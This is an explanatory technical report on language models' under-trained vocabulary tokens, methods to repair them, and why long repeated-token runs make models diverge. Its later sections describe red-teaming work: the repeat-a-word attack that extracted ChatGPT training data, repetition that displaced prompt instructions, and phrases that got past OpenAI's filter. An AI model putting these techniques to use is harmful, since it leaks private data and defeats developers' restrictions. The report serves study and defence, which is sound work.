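Even the repetition column probably overestimates how many faulty entries users can run into. The scan includes reserved tokens and partial characters, which ordinary text rarely or never produces. It also requires an exact match, so a copy without the token's leading space counts as a failure. Land and Bartolo note that models often drop that space.

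Counting characters is the most doubtful criterion. A model receives a token's number, not its letters, so it can give the length only if it has learned the spelling or the length from other text. It could use a word well without knowing either. In Llama-3.1-8B, 24.7 percent of the flagged entries failed only the counting task, compared with 15.1 percent in the 70B model, which has the same vocabulary. This suggests that the task partly measures the model's general ability.

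Tang and colleagues reply that the great majority of entries in each vocabulary pass the counting task, so the failures are largely specific to certain tokens. Their repair results partly support this. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5,745 entries failed only at counting, and the published fix rates imply that the model counted correctly for at least nine in ten of these once it received the same text as smaller tokens. However, the repair tries several ways of splitting each entry and keeps one that works on similar questions, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses.

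A counting failure is therefore better described as a gap in the model's knowledge of an entry than as a misreading of the input. The repetition column is more relevant for judging whether a model can read its own vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo's figure is the better guide to entries that hardly work.

### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber's repair adjusts the network's internal values while the model runs. It first identifies neurons in the feed-forward blocks that are active for over 99 percent of normal tokens, and others that are inactive for all of them. When the model processes a faulty token, the tool adds a constant to the neurons that should be active and divides the values of those that should be inactive. In Llama 2 7B, it does this in layers 19 to 28. The repair works for about half of faulty entries, but *GlitchProber* reports that it also lowered the model's score on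 MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 45.3 to 41.7 percent.

GlitchEdit changes the faulty embedding. *GlitchPatch* describes it as mixing the vector with those of one to ten normal neighbours, in proportions that increase by a tenth at a time, and accepting a mixture based on how the model then behaves. This adds no computation when the model runs. But neighbouring vectors belong to other strings, so a mixture can work like a normal embedding without identifying the entry's own string, which may be why many entries stay broken.

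GlitchCleaner adds a trainable adapter, with less than 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model, to the feed-forward blocks of the later layers. A gate switches the adapter on only if the input contains an entry from a list of known faulty ones. Fan and colleagues trained the adapter on questions about those entries and the correct answers, and report an average repair rate of 86.88 percent across five models. They do not describe keeping any entries out of training for testing, so part of that figure may be memorization. The gate protects performance on ordinary inputs. Average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 31.4 to 31.0 percent, whereas retraining the whole model on the same kind of data lowered it to 25.5 percent.

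Tang and colleagues compared all three with their own method, GlitchPatch, on the ten models. They also tested the repairs on their practical tasks (names, copying and code) in five of the models. Without repair, the models got 45.2 percent of the tasks right.

| Repair | What it changes | Entries fixed | Accuracy on practical tasks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal values during use | 24.63% | 46.8% | About 9.2% |
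| GlitchEdit | The faulty embeddings | 58.39% | 51.9% | None |
| GlitchCleaner | A gated adapter | 70.73% | 57.9% | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens the model receives | 85.10% | 67.8% | Under 0.1% |

Tang and colleagues report far lower figures for GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner than the methods' developers do. This may be because they tested different models, and because a team that re-implements a rival's method seldom tunes it as carefully as its own. Their broader definition of a fault doesn't explain the gap, since the two methods fixed an even smaller share of entries, 22.9 and 68.3 percent, when only repetition failures were counted. The ranking is plausible, but independent tests would make it more convincing.

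### How GlitchPatch works

The obvious way to repair a faulty entry from outside the model is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the tokenizer outputs its two parts instead. Tang and colleagues tried this first, and the share of faulty entries in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.17 to 18.91 percent. The change fixed 36.82 percent of the 22,026 faulty entries, or about 8,100, but broke 9.73 percent of the 106,230 normal ones, or about 10,300.

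The damage occurs because other tokens depend on the same rule. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a faulty entry, but the tokenizer also needs it to build the normal entry "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens and fails the tests. Deleting more rules further down the chain broke even more normal entries.

GlitchPatch runs the tokenizer with its rules unchanged, then uses a lookup table to replace each faulty token with smaller ones. "Infrastructure" stays whole because "rastructure" is only an intermediate step and never appears in the output. Models can often handle these alternative splits, but some work better than others, so the method must choose one for each entry.

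To find possible replacements for a faulty entry, the repair method treats the gaps between the entry's bytes as points on a line. Each normal token that matches a stretch of the text links two points, and any chain of links from start to end is a candidate, including splits that the merge rules would never produce. Limiting the search to pieces from the merge history lowered the fix rate on Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50 to 73.82 percent.

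There are usually too many paths to test them all, so a cheap score ranks them first:

*J* = Σ *f*(*v*<sub>j</sub>) + 0.5 Σ *f*(*v*<sub>j−1</sub>, *v*<sub>j</sub>) + 0.02 Δ

The function *f* is the share of three short questions that the model fails about a token or about a pair of neighbouring tokens, and Δ is the number of extra tokens the replacement adds. The eight paths with the lowest scores go on to fuller tests. Each must pass one question on repeating, one on spelling and one on counting. The method then asks 12 more questions and computes a utility:

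*U* = *N*<sub>fix</sub>/12 − 2 *N*<sub>reg</sub>/*m* − 0.02 Δ/8

*N*<sub>fix</sub> is the number of questions that the model failed with the original token and now passes, *N*<sub>reg</sub> is the number it used to pass and now fails, and *m* is the number it passed originally. Suppose the model passed 8 of the 12 questions with the original token. A three-token path that repairs three failures and breaks nothing scores 0.25 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.245. Another three-token path that repairs all four failures but breaks one question the model used to pass scores 0.333 − 0.25 − 0.005 = 0.078. The method picks the first path because it gives more weight to a new error than to a repaired one. The best path replaces the original token only if it scores above 0.05 and passes four final questions.

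GlitchPatch chooses a path for each entry, which repairs far more entries than applying one rule to all of them. When Tang and colleagues replaced every faulty token with the two parts of its last merge, they fixed 38 to 44 percent in three models. Splitting into single characters or bytes fixed 48 to 54 percent, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch fixed 85 to 89 percent in the same models. Across all ten models, it reduced the average share of faulty entries from 14.88 to 2.27 percent.

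No normal entry got worse, but this follows from the design, since the table contains only faulty entries. The selection questions also cover the same three skills as the final test, though in different words. The practical tasks better measure what users gain, and about a third of the answers to those tasks were still wrong after the repair.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 faulty entries, or 5 percent, had no usable alternative path because they are single bytes or other short units that the vocabulary cannot split further. Another 5.6 percent had a path, but the best one brought too little improvement. The fix rate was 85.4 percent for entries with one to three paths and 98.7 percent for those with more than 50. A developer has to rebuild the table whenever the model's weights change, which takes between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors.

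### Preventing faulty entries

Developers could avoid much of this work by building the vocabulary from the right text. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and handling users' input, and making the tokenizer's corpus representative of the model's. They also suggest running the round-trip check on the finished tokenizer and looking for unused vectors after a small trial run. Because StarCoder2's tokenizer corpus is public, they could trace some of the tokenizer's leftover entries to their source. Several entries of run-together placeholder Latin came from one file demonstrating long Java variable names, and several Swiss German entries came from one list of word-game solutions. Limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count might prevent this.

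Developers could also trim the vocabulary before training by removing entries that hardly occur in the model's own corpus. This is simple for a leftover user name, because the tokenizer then splits the name into smaller pieces that the model gets plenty of training on. Fragments such as "rastructure" are harder to remove, because the tokenizer needs them to build longer words. It would have to keep the merge rule but never output the fragment, which is what GlitchPatch achieves after training. Another option is BPE-dropout, which randomly skips merges during training so that the model sees the fragments too. Land and Bartolo knew of no direct comparisons on leading models.

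More training may also help. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 faulty entries in one version of Mistral-7B and 1,020 in a later one. They attribute the drop to larger and broader training data. But even the best of the ten models in the 2026 scan failed to repeat 6.8 percent of its entries.

Byte-level models such as ByT5, from 2022, avoid leftover names because they read raw bytes and have no learned vocabulary. They are slower, however, because one token covers about four bytes of English, so the input becomes about four times as long. A standard network compares each position with all earlier ones, so it makes about sixteen times as many comparisons. Newer designs reduce this work by using special layers at the start and end of the network, or by varying the amount of computation in between. Land and Bartolo wrote in 2024 that few developers had adopted them, and all ten models in the 2026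 scan still use byte-pair encoding.

A model that read bytes could easily copy a rare name, but it would still have learned little about what the name refers to. A few byte values would also remain almost untrained, because they occur only in characters that the Unicode standard has not yet assigned. Such characters do appear on web pages, and a script can easily produce them. StarCoder2's otherwise conventional vocabulary lacks an entry for one of these bytes, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

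## What happens when a word is repeated thousands of times?

Even an ordinary word can make a model fail if the text repeats it enough times. In the best-documented case, from 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It did so several hundred times, then wrote unrelated text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. Researchers use the term "divergence" for the point at which a model stops repeating the word.

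When a word is repeated thousands of times, a model may leak training data, ignore instructions elsewhere in the prompt, or produce a very long answer that costs money to generate.

### Training data from ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that ran ChatGPT at the time. They first gave it random five-token snippets of Wikipedia to continue, a method that extracts memorized text from models without chat training. Only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to copied passages, compared with 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but is not built for conversation. Either the chat model had memorized much less, or its post-training was keeping it from reproducing what it had memorized.

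The repetition experiment suggested that the chat model had memorized training text that it normally kept out of its answers. Much of what it wrote after it stopped repeating the word was nonsense, but roughly 3 percent of the output was copied from training text, about 150 times the rate with the Wikipedia snippets. The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023) reports a share of over 5 percent in the strongest setting.

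The researchers then gave both models all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest copied passages. The chat model completed 3.5 percent of the passages exactly, and the instruct model completed 75 percent. The two models had evidently memorized the same text in pretraining, but this ordinary test revealed almost none of it in the chat model.

The team spent $200 on queries, and the 2023 paper reports that this produced over 10,000 distinct copied passages. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* by Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), reports 27,171, which cost less than a cent each. The passages included paragraphs from novels, program code and the abstract of a research article. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long.

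In 2023 the team searched 15,000 outputs for names, addresses, birthdays and other personal details, and checked what they found against known web text. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9 percent contained memorized personal details. The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which a pattern-matching program found in 9.5 percent.

ChatGPT had about a hundred million weekly users at the time, yet the team knew of nobody who had noticed how often it could emit training data. Several people had seen the strange behaviour in August 2023 but hadn't recognized the text as training data. Ordinary use is unlikely to show how a model responds to inputs that people have no reason to type.

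### How the researchers recognized copied text

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training text, so they searched nine terabytes of text merged from four large open datasets (the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma). To make the search fast, they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it. A program can then find a string by repeatedly halving the range, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Searching nine trillion positions takes only about 43 halvings.

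A passage counted as memorized if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the reference text exactly. The team chose this length by checking how much recent news articles overlapped by chance with older datasets. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that to be safe. They also excluded strings with little variety, such as runs of blanks.

The automatic check misses many matches because its reference text covers only part of the web. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, while the automatic check had found 70. The manual count was higher partly because it also included near-exact matches. The published shares are therefore better read as lower limits.

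How much ChatGPT had memorized in total is much less certain. Over 93 percent of the copied passages turned up only once. A simple form of the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for predicting unseen items, puts the chance that the next item is new at

*N*<sub>1</sub> / *N*

where *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of items seen exactly once and *N* is the number of all sightings, repeats included. For ChatGPT this gives over 80 percent, so the supply was nowhere near exhausted. Nasr and colleagues used a more elaborate version to estimate at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but warned that they had far too few examples for the method to be reliable. Their larger guess, about a gigabyte of text, assumes that ChatGPT's output follows the same curve as that of GPT-J.

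### One-token words and longer words

The chat model leaked training data only when the repeated word was a single token. With words of two or more tokens, it either kept repeating the word correctly or replied that the task would not be productive.

OpenAI did not reveal the chat model's probabilities, so the researchers measured the effect on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead, using 40 words. After about 250 copies of a one-token word, the probability of another copy fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, the probability stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand copies.

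These probabilities are for a single further copy, so small differences between them have a large effect over a long run. At 90 percent, a run lasts only about nine more copies on average. At exactly 99 percent, a model that samples words according to their probabilities would complete another thousand copies about once in 23,000 attempts. An even chance of 3,000 more copies requires a probability of about 99.98 percent. A model that repeats a word thousands of times must therefore assign each further copy a probability much closer to 100 percent than "above 99 percent" suggests.

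The collapse is surprising because other researchers had seen the probability of a repeated word rise with almost every copy in shorter runs. The probability can rise over the first hundred copies and the repetition can still break down in the next few hundred. Nasr and colleagues could not explain why one-token words are less stable. Later work has looked for the cause in attention sinks, which are positions that receive a very large share of the network's attention.

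Even among one-token words, the most productive yielded over 100 times as much copied text as the least productive, partly because they caused divergence more often and partly because more of the text that followed was copied. Someone who tests only a few words could easily miss the problem.

### Do other models diverge?

All 12 open models the team tested diverged, but at very different rates. OPT 1.3B diverged in 32.3 percent of runs, and Pythia 1.4B, a model of similar size, in 85.3 percent. After diverging, the models almost never produced memorized text. LLaMA 65B did so in fewer than 0.14 percent of cases, although it readily produced copied passages when given snippets of Wikipedia.

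Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved more like the open models. It diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 runs, and 0.35 percent of the tokens in those runs came from copied passages. The passages came from 23 documents, and recovering them cost the team $113, about five dollars per document. Divergence is common, but GPT-3.5 is the only model documented to leak a large amount of text cheaply.

Repeating a word did not make GPT-4 leak training text, but GPT-4 had also memorized training text. When Nasr and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 passages they had extracted from GPT-3.5, 11.4 percent of its output was copied text, almost none of it from those passages.

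### Ignored instructions and long answers

Engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox had found a different problem months earlier. In April 2023, while checking the company's own AI features, they noticed that repeated characters in a user's text could make OpenAI's models ignore the rest of the prompt. By October they had traced the effect to repeated tokens (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024, *Bye Bye Bye*).

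In one test, thousands of copies of a common word were placed between two questions. GPT-3.5 answered only the second, with one sentence that it repeated until it reached its length limit. In another test, the model was supposed to describe text supplied with the question but wrote about the health of dogs instead. Many applications combine the developer's instructions with text from a user. If the user's text can displace the instructions, any restrictions in them may stop working.

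Breitenbach and Wood report that GPT-4 was also susceptible, but they give single examples and no failure rates. They also include no control with ordinary prose of the same length, so some of the effect may come from the distance between the first question and the answer rather than the repetition.

The long answers came from requests that the model carried out correctly. Asked to repeat a two-token phrase endlessly, GPT-4 was still doing so when the connection timed out after ten minutes. By then it had returned over 10,700 tokens from an eight-token prompt, or more than 1,300 for each input token. That was a third of the maximum length, so Breitenbach and Wood estimated that the full answer might have taken half an hour. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, longer phrases did not leak text because the model kept repeating them steadily, which also makes them well suited to wasting computing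 time.

### How OpenAI closed the gap

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the leak on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day disclosure period. Around that time, OpenAI began to reject prompts that contained many copies of a single token. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had also begun to flag requests for endless repetition as a possible breach of its rules.

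The filter blocked little beyond the published attack. In early January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood got past it by repeating two-token phrases thousands of times in the prompt. GPT-3.5 responded with text from a software manual, and GPT-4 with a passage from the Book of Genesis. Breitenbach and Wood informed OpenAI on 24 January. By 29 January, the filter also blocked repeated phrases of several tokens, and OpenAI had added a server time limit for long requests, though it did not confirm that the long requests were a bug.

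These results seem to contradict the finding that longer words never caused a leak, but the set-ups differed. Nasr and colleagues mostly had the model produce the copies, whereas Breitenbach and Wood supplied thousands of them. Breitenbach and Wood also found their first phrase by chance and then used a script to find others that worked, so their phrases are not typical.

The evidence that these outputs were memorized is weaker than for the original attack. The passage from the manual matched in four stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, all shorter than the 50 tokens that Nasr and colleagues required, but four matches from one page are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Genesis passage was close but not identical to a particular English translation, and did not appear every time. It also shows little about private data, since the Bible is among the most widely copied texts. OpenAI nevertheless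 confirmed that both findings were leaks of training data.

Two rounds of filtering were needed to cover inputs that differ only in the number of tokens in the repeated phrase, and neither round changed what the models had memorized. The blog post compares this to blocking one known attack on a website without fixing the faulty code. The 2025 paper also describes the particular attack as patched and the general problem of divergence as unsolved.

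### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a systematic retest of long repetition on current closed models. The closest is a small experiment in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), a paper mainly about getting requests past the filters in front of a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the word and then diverged, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating. The experiment did not include an attempt to extract training data. The result shows that a commercial model could still diverge in 2025, but not how often this happened or whether it leaked any training data. The GPT-5-mini result is weak evidence about OpenAI's larger models.

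*Retracing the Past* (2025) links divergence to sudden rises in the model's uncertainty about the next token, and uses that uncertainty to extract memorized text. It reports extraction rates of up to 22.2 percent for Llama 2 70B and 16.0 percent for LLaMA 65B, both older open models. These rates are far higher than those for LLaMA 65B in the repetition test, so a low rate under simple repetition does not show that a model is safe from other methods.

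Most recent reports describe the opposite failure, in which a model starts repeating itself without being asked. This can happen even when the user's prompt is ordinary. The model's output becomes part of its input as it writes, so a loop gradually fills the input with text that is almost absent from the training data.

The best-supported of these reports is *"Are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a thread on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor. A user saw Claude Opus 4.6 repeat the same word for about 1,000 tokens during a long stretch of reasoning. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue and that they had also seen it in models from DeepSeek and in OpenAI's Codex. Their reply makes the report more credible, but they did not say how often the problem occurs.

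Other accounts come from single users. In *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a developer describes costly loops in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on three hosting services, which suggests that the model is the cause rather than one company's servers. *Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks* (2026) describes an endless loop after a routine programming question. The weakest evidence is *Workspace Agent stuck in a loop* (2026), in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 sent the same reply whatever the user wrote. The user could not reproduce the problem on demand, and the software around the model may have caused it.

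None of these accounts involves GPT-6. A widely shared story mentions both GPT-6 and looping, but Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) explains that the model that looped was the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. GPT-6 Astra reduced the looping by editing 0.016 percent of Qwen's weights. Before the edit, Qwen repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens on 93 percent of 500 mathematics problems, and it scored 7.9 percent. After the edit, it looped on 33.1 percent and scored 48.1 percent. The unedited model scores 44 to 52 percent with its long reasoning mode switched off, so it could already do much of the mathematics.

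This is the only recent case with a measured rate, and the rate comes from a very small model, so it is weak evidence of how often large commercial models loop. Attackers may also try to cause such loops, which *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) treats as a possible way to raise a provider's costs or disrupt its service.

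## Why does repetition confuse the network?

Language models process the first token of a text in a special way, and a long run of identical tokens can trigger the same process. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this effect to a few neurons in open models. The paper explains much of how repetition disrupts a model, but not why ChatGPT then produced its training data.

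### How attention works

A language model consists of many layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block passes information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query at position *i* with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

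*α*<sub>ij</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d*) / Σ<sub>m≤i</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>m</sub> / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query or key, and *α*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

*o*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j≤i</sub> *α*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to distribute all its attention even if nothing in the text is relevant. The first token has nothing before it, so all its attention goes to itself, and the head's output there is just that token's value.

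Most recent open models represent word order with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. It doesn't rotate the values, so every copy of a repeated token has the same value vector in the first layer.

### Attention sinks

Most heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this position an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 percent of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads had a sink on natural text and 91 percent had one on random tokens, so the meaning of the first token hardly matters.

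A sink absorbs attention that a head doesn't need. The first token's value vector is unusually small, so attending to it adds little to the output. To test this explanation, Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1, and no sinks formed. With standard attention, sinks appeared early in pretraining. Post-training barely changed them, so chat models have them too.

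*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes another interpretation, in which the model stores information in the sink and retrieves it later. Both interpretations predict the same attention pattern, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell them apart.

It is also unclear whether models need sinks. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), completely removing them lowers performance. But in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding a gate to each head's output removed most of the sinks, with little effect on how well the models predicted text. A model may need its sinks only if it learned to rely on them during training.

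### How copies come to resemble the first token

Yona and colleagues traced the sink in Llama 2 7B to the model's first two layers. In the first layer, attention heads tend to give little weight to a token's own value and more to the values of other tokens. A token in the middle of a sentence therefore ends up with a mixture of other tokens' values, while the first token has only its own. After this layer, a single neuron can perfectly separate first tokens from later ones. In the second layer, two neurons respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's vector. The enlarged vector then attracts attention in later layers.

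Sun and colleagues describe the enlarging step in more detail. For a few entries of the vector, the feed-forward block's output is roughly

λ (*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the token's vector at that point, *s* is a fixed direction and λ is a large number. A vector that points half as far in that direction gets only a quarter of the boost, so most tokens are hardly affected. First tokens almost always get the full boost. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98 percent of vocabulary entries had an enlarged vector when placed first. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, so an under-trained token may fail to form a sink even at the start of a text.

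In a long run of "apple", nearly all the tokens that a late copy attends to are also "apple" and have the same value. Averaging identical values gives that value back, so the first layer's output for a late copy is almost the same as for "apple" on its own, and the second layer enlarges its vector too. The text then has hundreds of sinks instead of one, and the copies attract far more attention than ordinary words would. Yona and colleagues report that this took about 450 copies in LLaMA 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

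This may also explain why ChatGPT diverged on one-token words but repeated longer ones steadily. A word of two tokens gives the layer two different values to mix, so the result resembles neither token alone. This explanation is incomplete, because engineers at Dropbox later found two-token phrases that also caused leaks.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the central idea more directly by taking ordinary text without a start marker and forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1 percent to 84 percent in Llama 2 7B and from zero to 51 percent in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4 to 15 percent in Mistral 7B. Changing the first token's position encoding did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the five models.

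In their experiments, forcing self-attention in the first three layers reproduced at least 90 percent of the effect, but forcing it in the first layer alone did almost nothing in Llama 2 and Qwen2. In those models, marking the first token probably takes more than one layer.

### How the copies crowd out the prompt

In a typical test, an instruction comes before the repeated word. Suppose the instruction has *k* tokens, followed by *n* copies, and the last copy gives each instruction token *w* times as much attention as it gives each copy. The instruction's total share of the attention is then

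*s* = *wk* / (*wk* + *n*)

If *p* is the average value of the instruction tokens and *v* is the value of the repeated one, the head's output is *s p* + (1 − *s*) *v*. For the repeated token on its own, the output would be *v*. The two outputs differ by *s*(*p* − *v*), which shrinks as *n* grows. For an instruction of 20 tokens, the shares are:

| Copies | Instruction's share, equal attention (*w* = 1) | Instruction's share, tenfold attention (*w* = 10) |
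|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 91% |
| 200 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% |

Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a sequence consists of *k* fixed tokens followed by *n* copies of a token *x*, the model's final vector for the last copy converges, as *n* goes to infinity, to the vector it would compute for *x* alone. For a single layer, they show that the difference is at most a constant times *k*/*n*. The theorem covers any bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys, such as rotary encoding.

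The published proof extends this to deeper layers but skips a step. In those layers, the last copy also attends to early copies, which still contain some information about the instruction. This gap can be filled because the early copies' share of the attention also shrinks as the run gets longer.

In the limit, the model predicts the next word as if the user had typed only "apple". This fits the Dropbox engineers' finding that a long run of copies could make a model ignore an earlier question. But the theorem doesn't establish how many copies are enough, since the constant may be large. Yona and colleagues tested the effect on Llama 2 with a short prefix and 500 copies of a word. The first attention layer's output moved close to its output for that word alone.

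Without a prefix, *k* is zero and the copies are identical from the start. Gu and colleagues proved this for models with rotary encoding and tested it on sequences of 64 identical tokens. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to zero in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, because every copy had an enlarged vector and attention spread across all of them. In GPT-2 XL, 62 percent of heads kept their sink. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the embedding at each position, so its copies are never identical.

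Models built like GPT-2 should therefore be less confused by repetition. OPT 1.3B also uses learned position vectors, and in the 2023 tests it diverged much less often than Pythia 1.4B, which uses rotary encoding. This fits the prediction, but the models also differ in other ways. OPT still diverged often, so something else must contribute.

Kiya and colleagues found that a single different token can prevent the confusion in short sequences. When they placed one before 63 copies of a repeated token, the copies' vectors were no longer enlarged in three of five models. If the last copy attended equally to every token, the different token would get only 1.6 percent of its attention. The attention heads probably give an unusual token much more than that, as Yona and colleagues' description of the first layer implies. This would also explain why a repeated token that follows an ordinary prompt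 needs hundreds or thousands of copies to confuse the network.

### Why models lose count

A year earlier, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They showed that the final vectors for a sequence and for the same sequence with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, an effect they call representational collapse. The proof relies on position information fading to nothing with distance, which is not strictly true of rotary encoding, so measurements on real models matter.

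Computers store numbers with limited precision, so slightly different vectors can become identical. In the example above with equal attention, 1,000 copies together receive 98.039 percent of the attention, and 1,001 copies receive 98.041 percent. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of about 0.4 percentage points in this range, so it stores both as the same number.

In Gemma 7B, the difference between the two vectors approached the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart, which fits the idea that identical neighbours cause the problem.

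Barbero and colleagues link this collapse to errors in counting and copying. When they asked Gemini 1.5 to add up a long row of ones, it often gave 100, apparently defaulting to a common round number. When they asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to output "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, or when the prompt included a hint to check carefully. The improvement from the hint suggests that the model's internal vectors still held some information about the zero.

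The two theorems describe different ways the model loses information. Representational collapse makes it hard for the model to tell 1,000 copies from 1,001, which matters if a user wants an exact count. In Yona and colleagues' theorem, the model loses everything before the copies, including the instruction to repeat them.

### Switching the neurons off

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had identified cause the enlarged vectors by setting the neurons' output to zero. In Llama 2, with runs of 1,200 copies, this greatly shortened the vectors for both the start-of-text marker and the repeated tokens. They found similar results in LLaMA 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

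Zeroing the neurons also removes the normal sink, so the researchers designed a narrower patch. It reads the neuron's activity at the second token, where no sink should form, and uses that value at every later position. The first token keeps its sink. The table shows how the patch changed scores on five standard benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
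|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. This seems fair for the two LLaMA models, apart from the drop on TruthfulQA. Mistral scored lower on all five benchmarks, which suggests a small but real decline in performance.

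The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is weaker. The paper shows a few outputs from LLaMA 7B in which the unpatched model drifts into other text and the patched one keeps repeating the word, but it doesn't report how often this happens across many words or runs. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the neurons enlarge the vectors than that the enlarged vectors cause divergence. Yona and colleagues also found that some combinations of non-identical tokens trigger the same circuit, so a filter that only detects repeats does not address the underlying cause.

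### Words that do not fit the account

Some words, including three of the six in one test, never produced a sink in Llama 2, however often Yona and colleagues repeated them. The theorem applies to every token, so these exceptions need an explanation. These words can probably activate the enlarging neurons, because Sun and colleagues found that 99.65 percent of Llama 2's vocabulary had an enlarged vector in first position. Perhaps they need more copies than the tests used.

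Pythia is also difficult to explain. The 1.4-billion-parameter version diverged more often than OPT in the 2023 tests, so if sinks on the copies were the main cause of divergence, Pythia models should respond strongly to repeated tokens. But in Kiya and colleagues' repeated-token experiments, a slightly smaller Pythia showed the weakest and least consistent effect of the five models. The two studies used different model sizes and prompts, so running both tests on the same model would be more informative.

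The account also doesn't explain how sinks lead a model to leak training data, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. Their main example is a short passage about 3D printing that Pythia 12B wrote after 50 copies of a word. They compare it with a web page in Pythia's training text, but the wording differs. Many pages explain 3D printing in similar terms, so this is much weaker evidence of a leak than the exact 50-token matches from ChatGPT.

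### Does repetition imitate the end of a document?

Earlier work that extracted ChatGPT's training data suggested another explanation, that a long run of one token may affect the model much as a break between documents does. In pretraining, developers join many documents into one long stream, separated by a special marker. The model learns to disregard text before the marker because the next document is usually unrelated. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer's queries for the repeated tokens quickly became similar to its query for the start-of-text marker. The queries did not change this way for text sampled normally from the model.

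This explanation is largely compatible with Yona and colleagues' account. In both, the copies come to resemble the beginning of a text. Yona and colleagues describe how this happens in the early layers, while the earlier team measured the result in the last layer.

The document-marker explanation may also account for the leak. After a marker, the model has to start a new document, and in pretraining that document was usually a web page rather than an assistant's answer. The first position is a weaker cue that a new document is starting, because developers cut the training stream into fixed-length pieces that can begin mid-sentence.

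Kiya and colleagues showed that the start marker and the first position can each create a sink. When they moved the marker to the sixteenth position in Llama 2, 76 percent of heads had a sink there, while 92 percent still had one on the ordinary word that was now first. To find out which resemblance matters for divergence, researchers could apply Yona and colleagues' patch and check whether it also removes the last-layer similarity to the marker.

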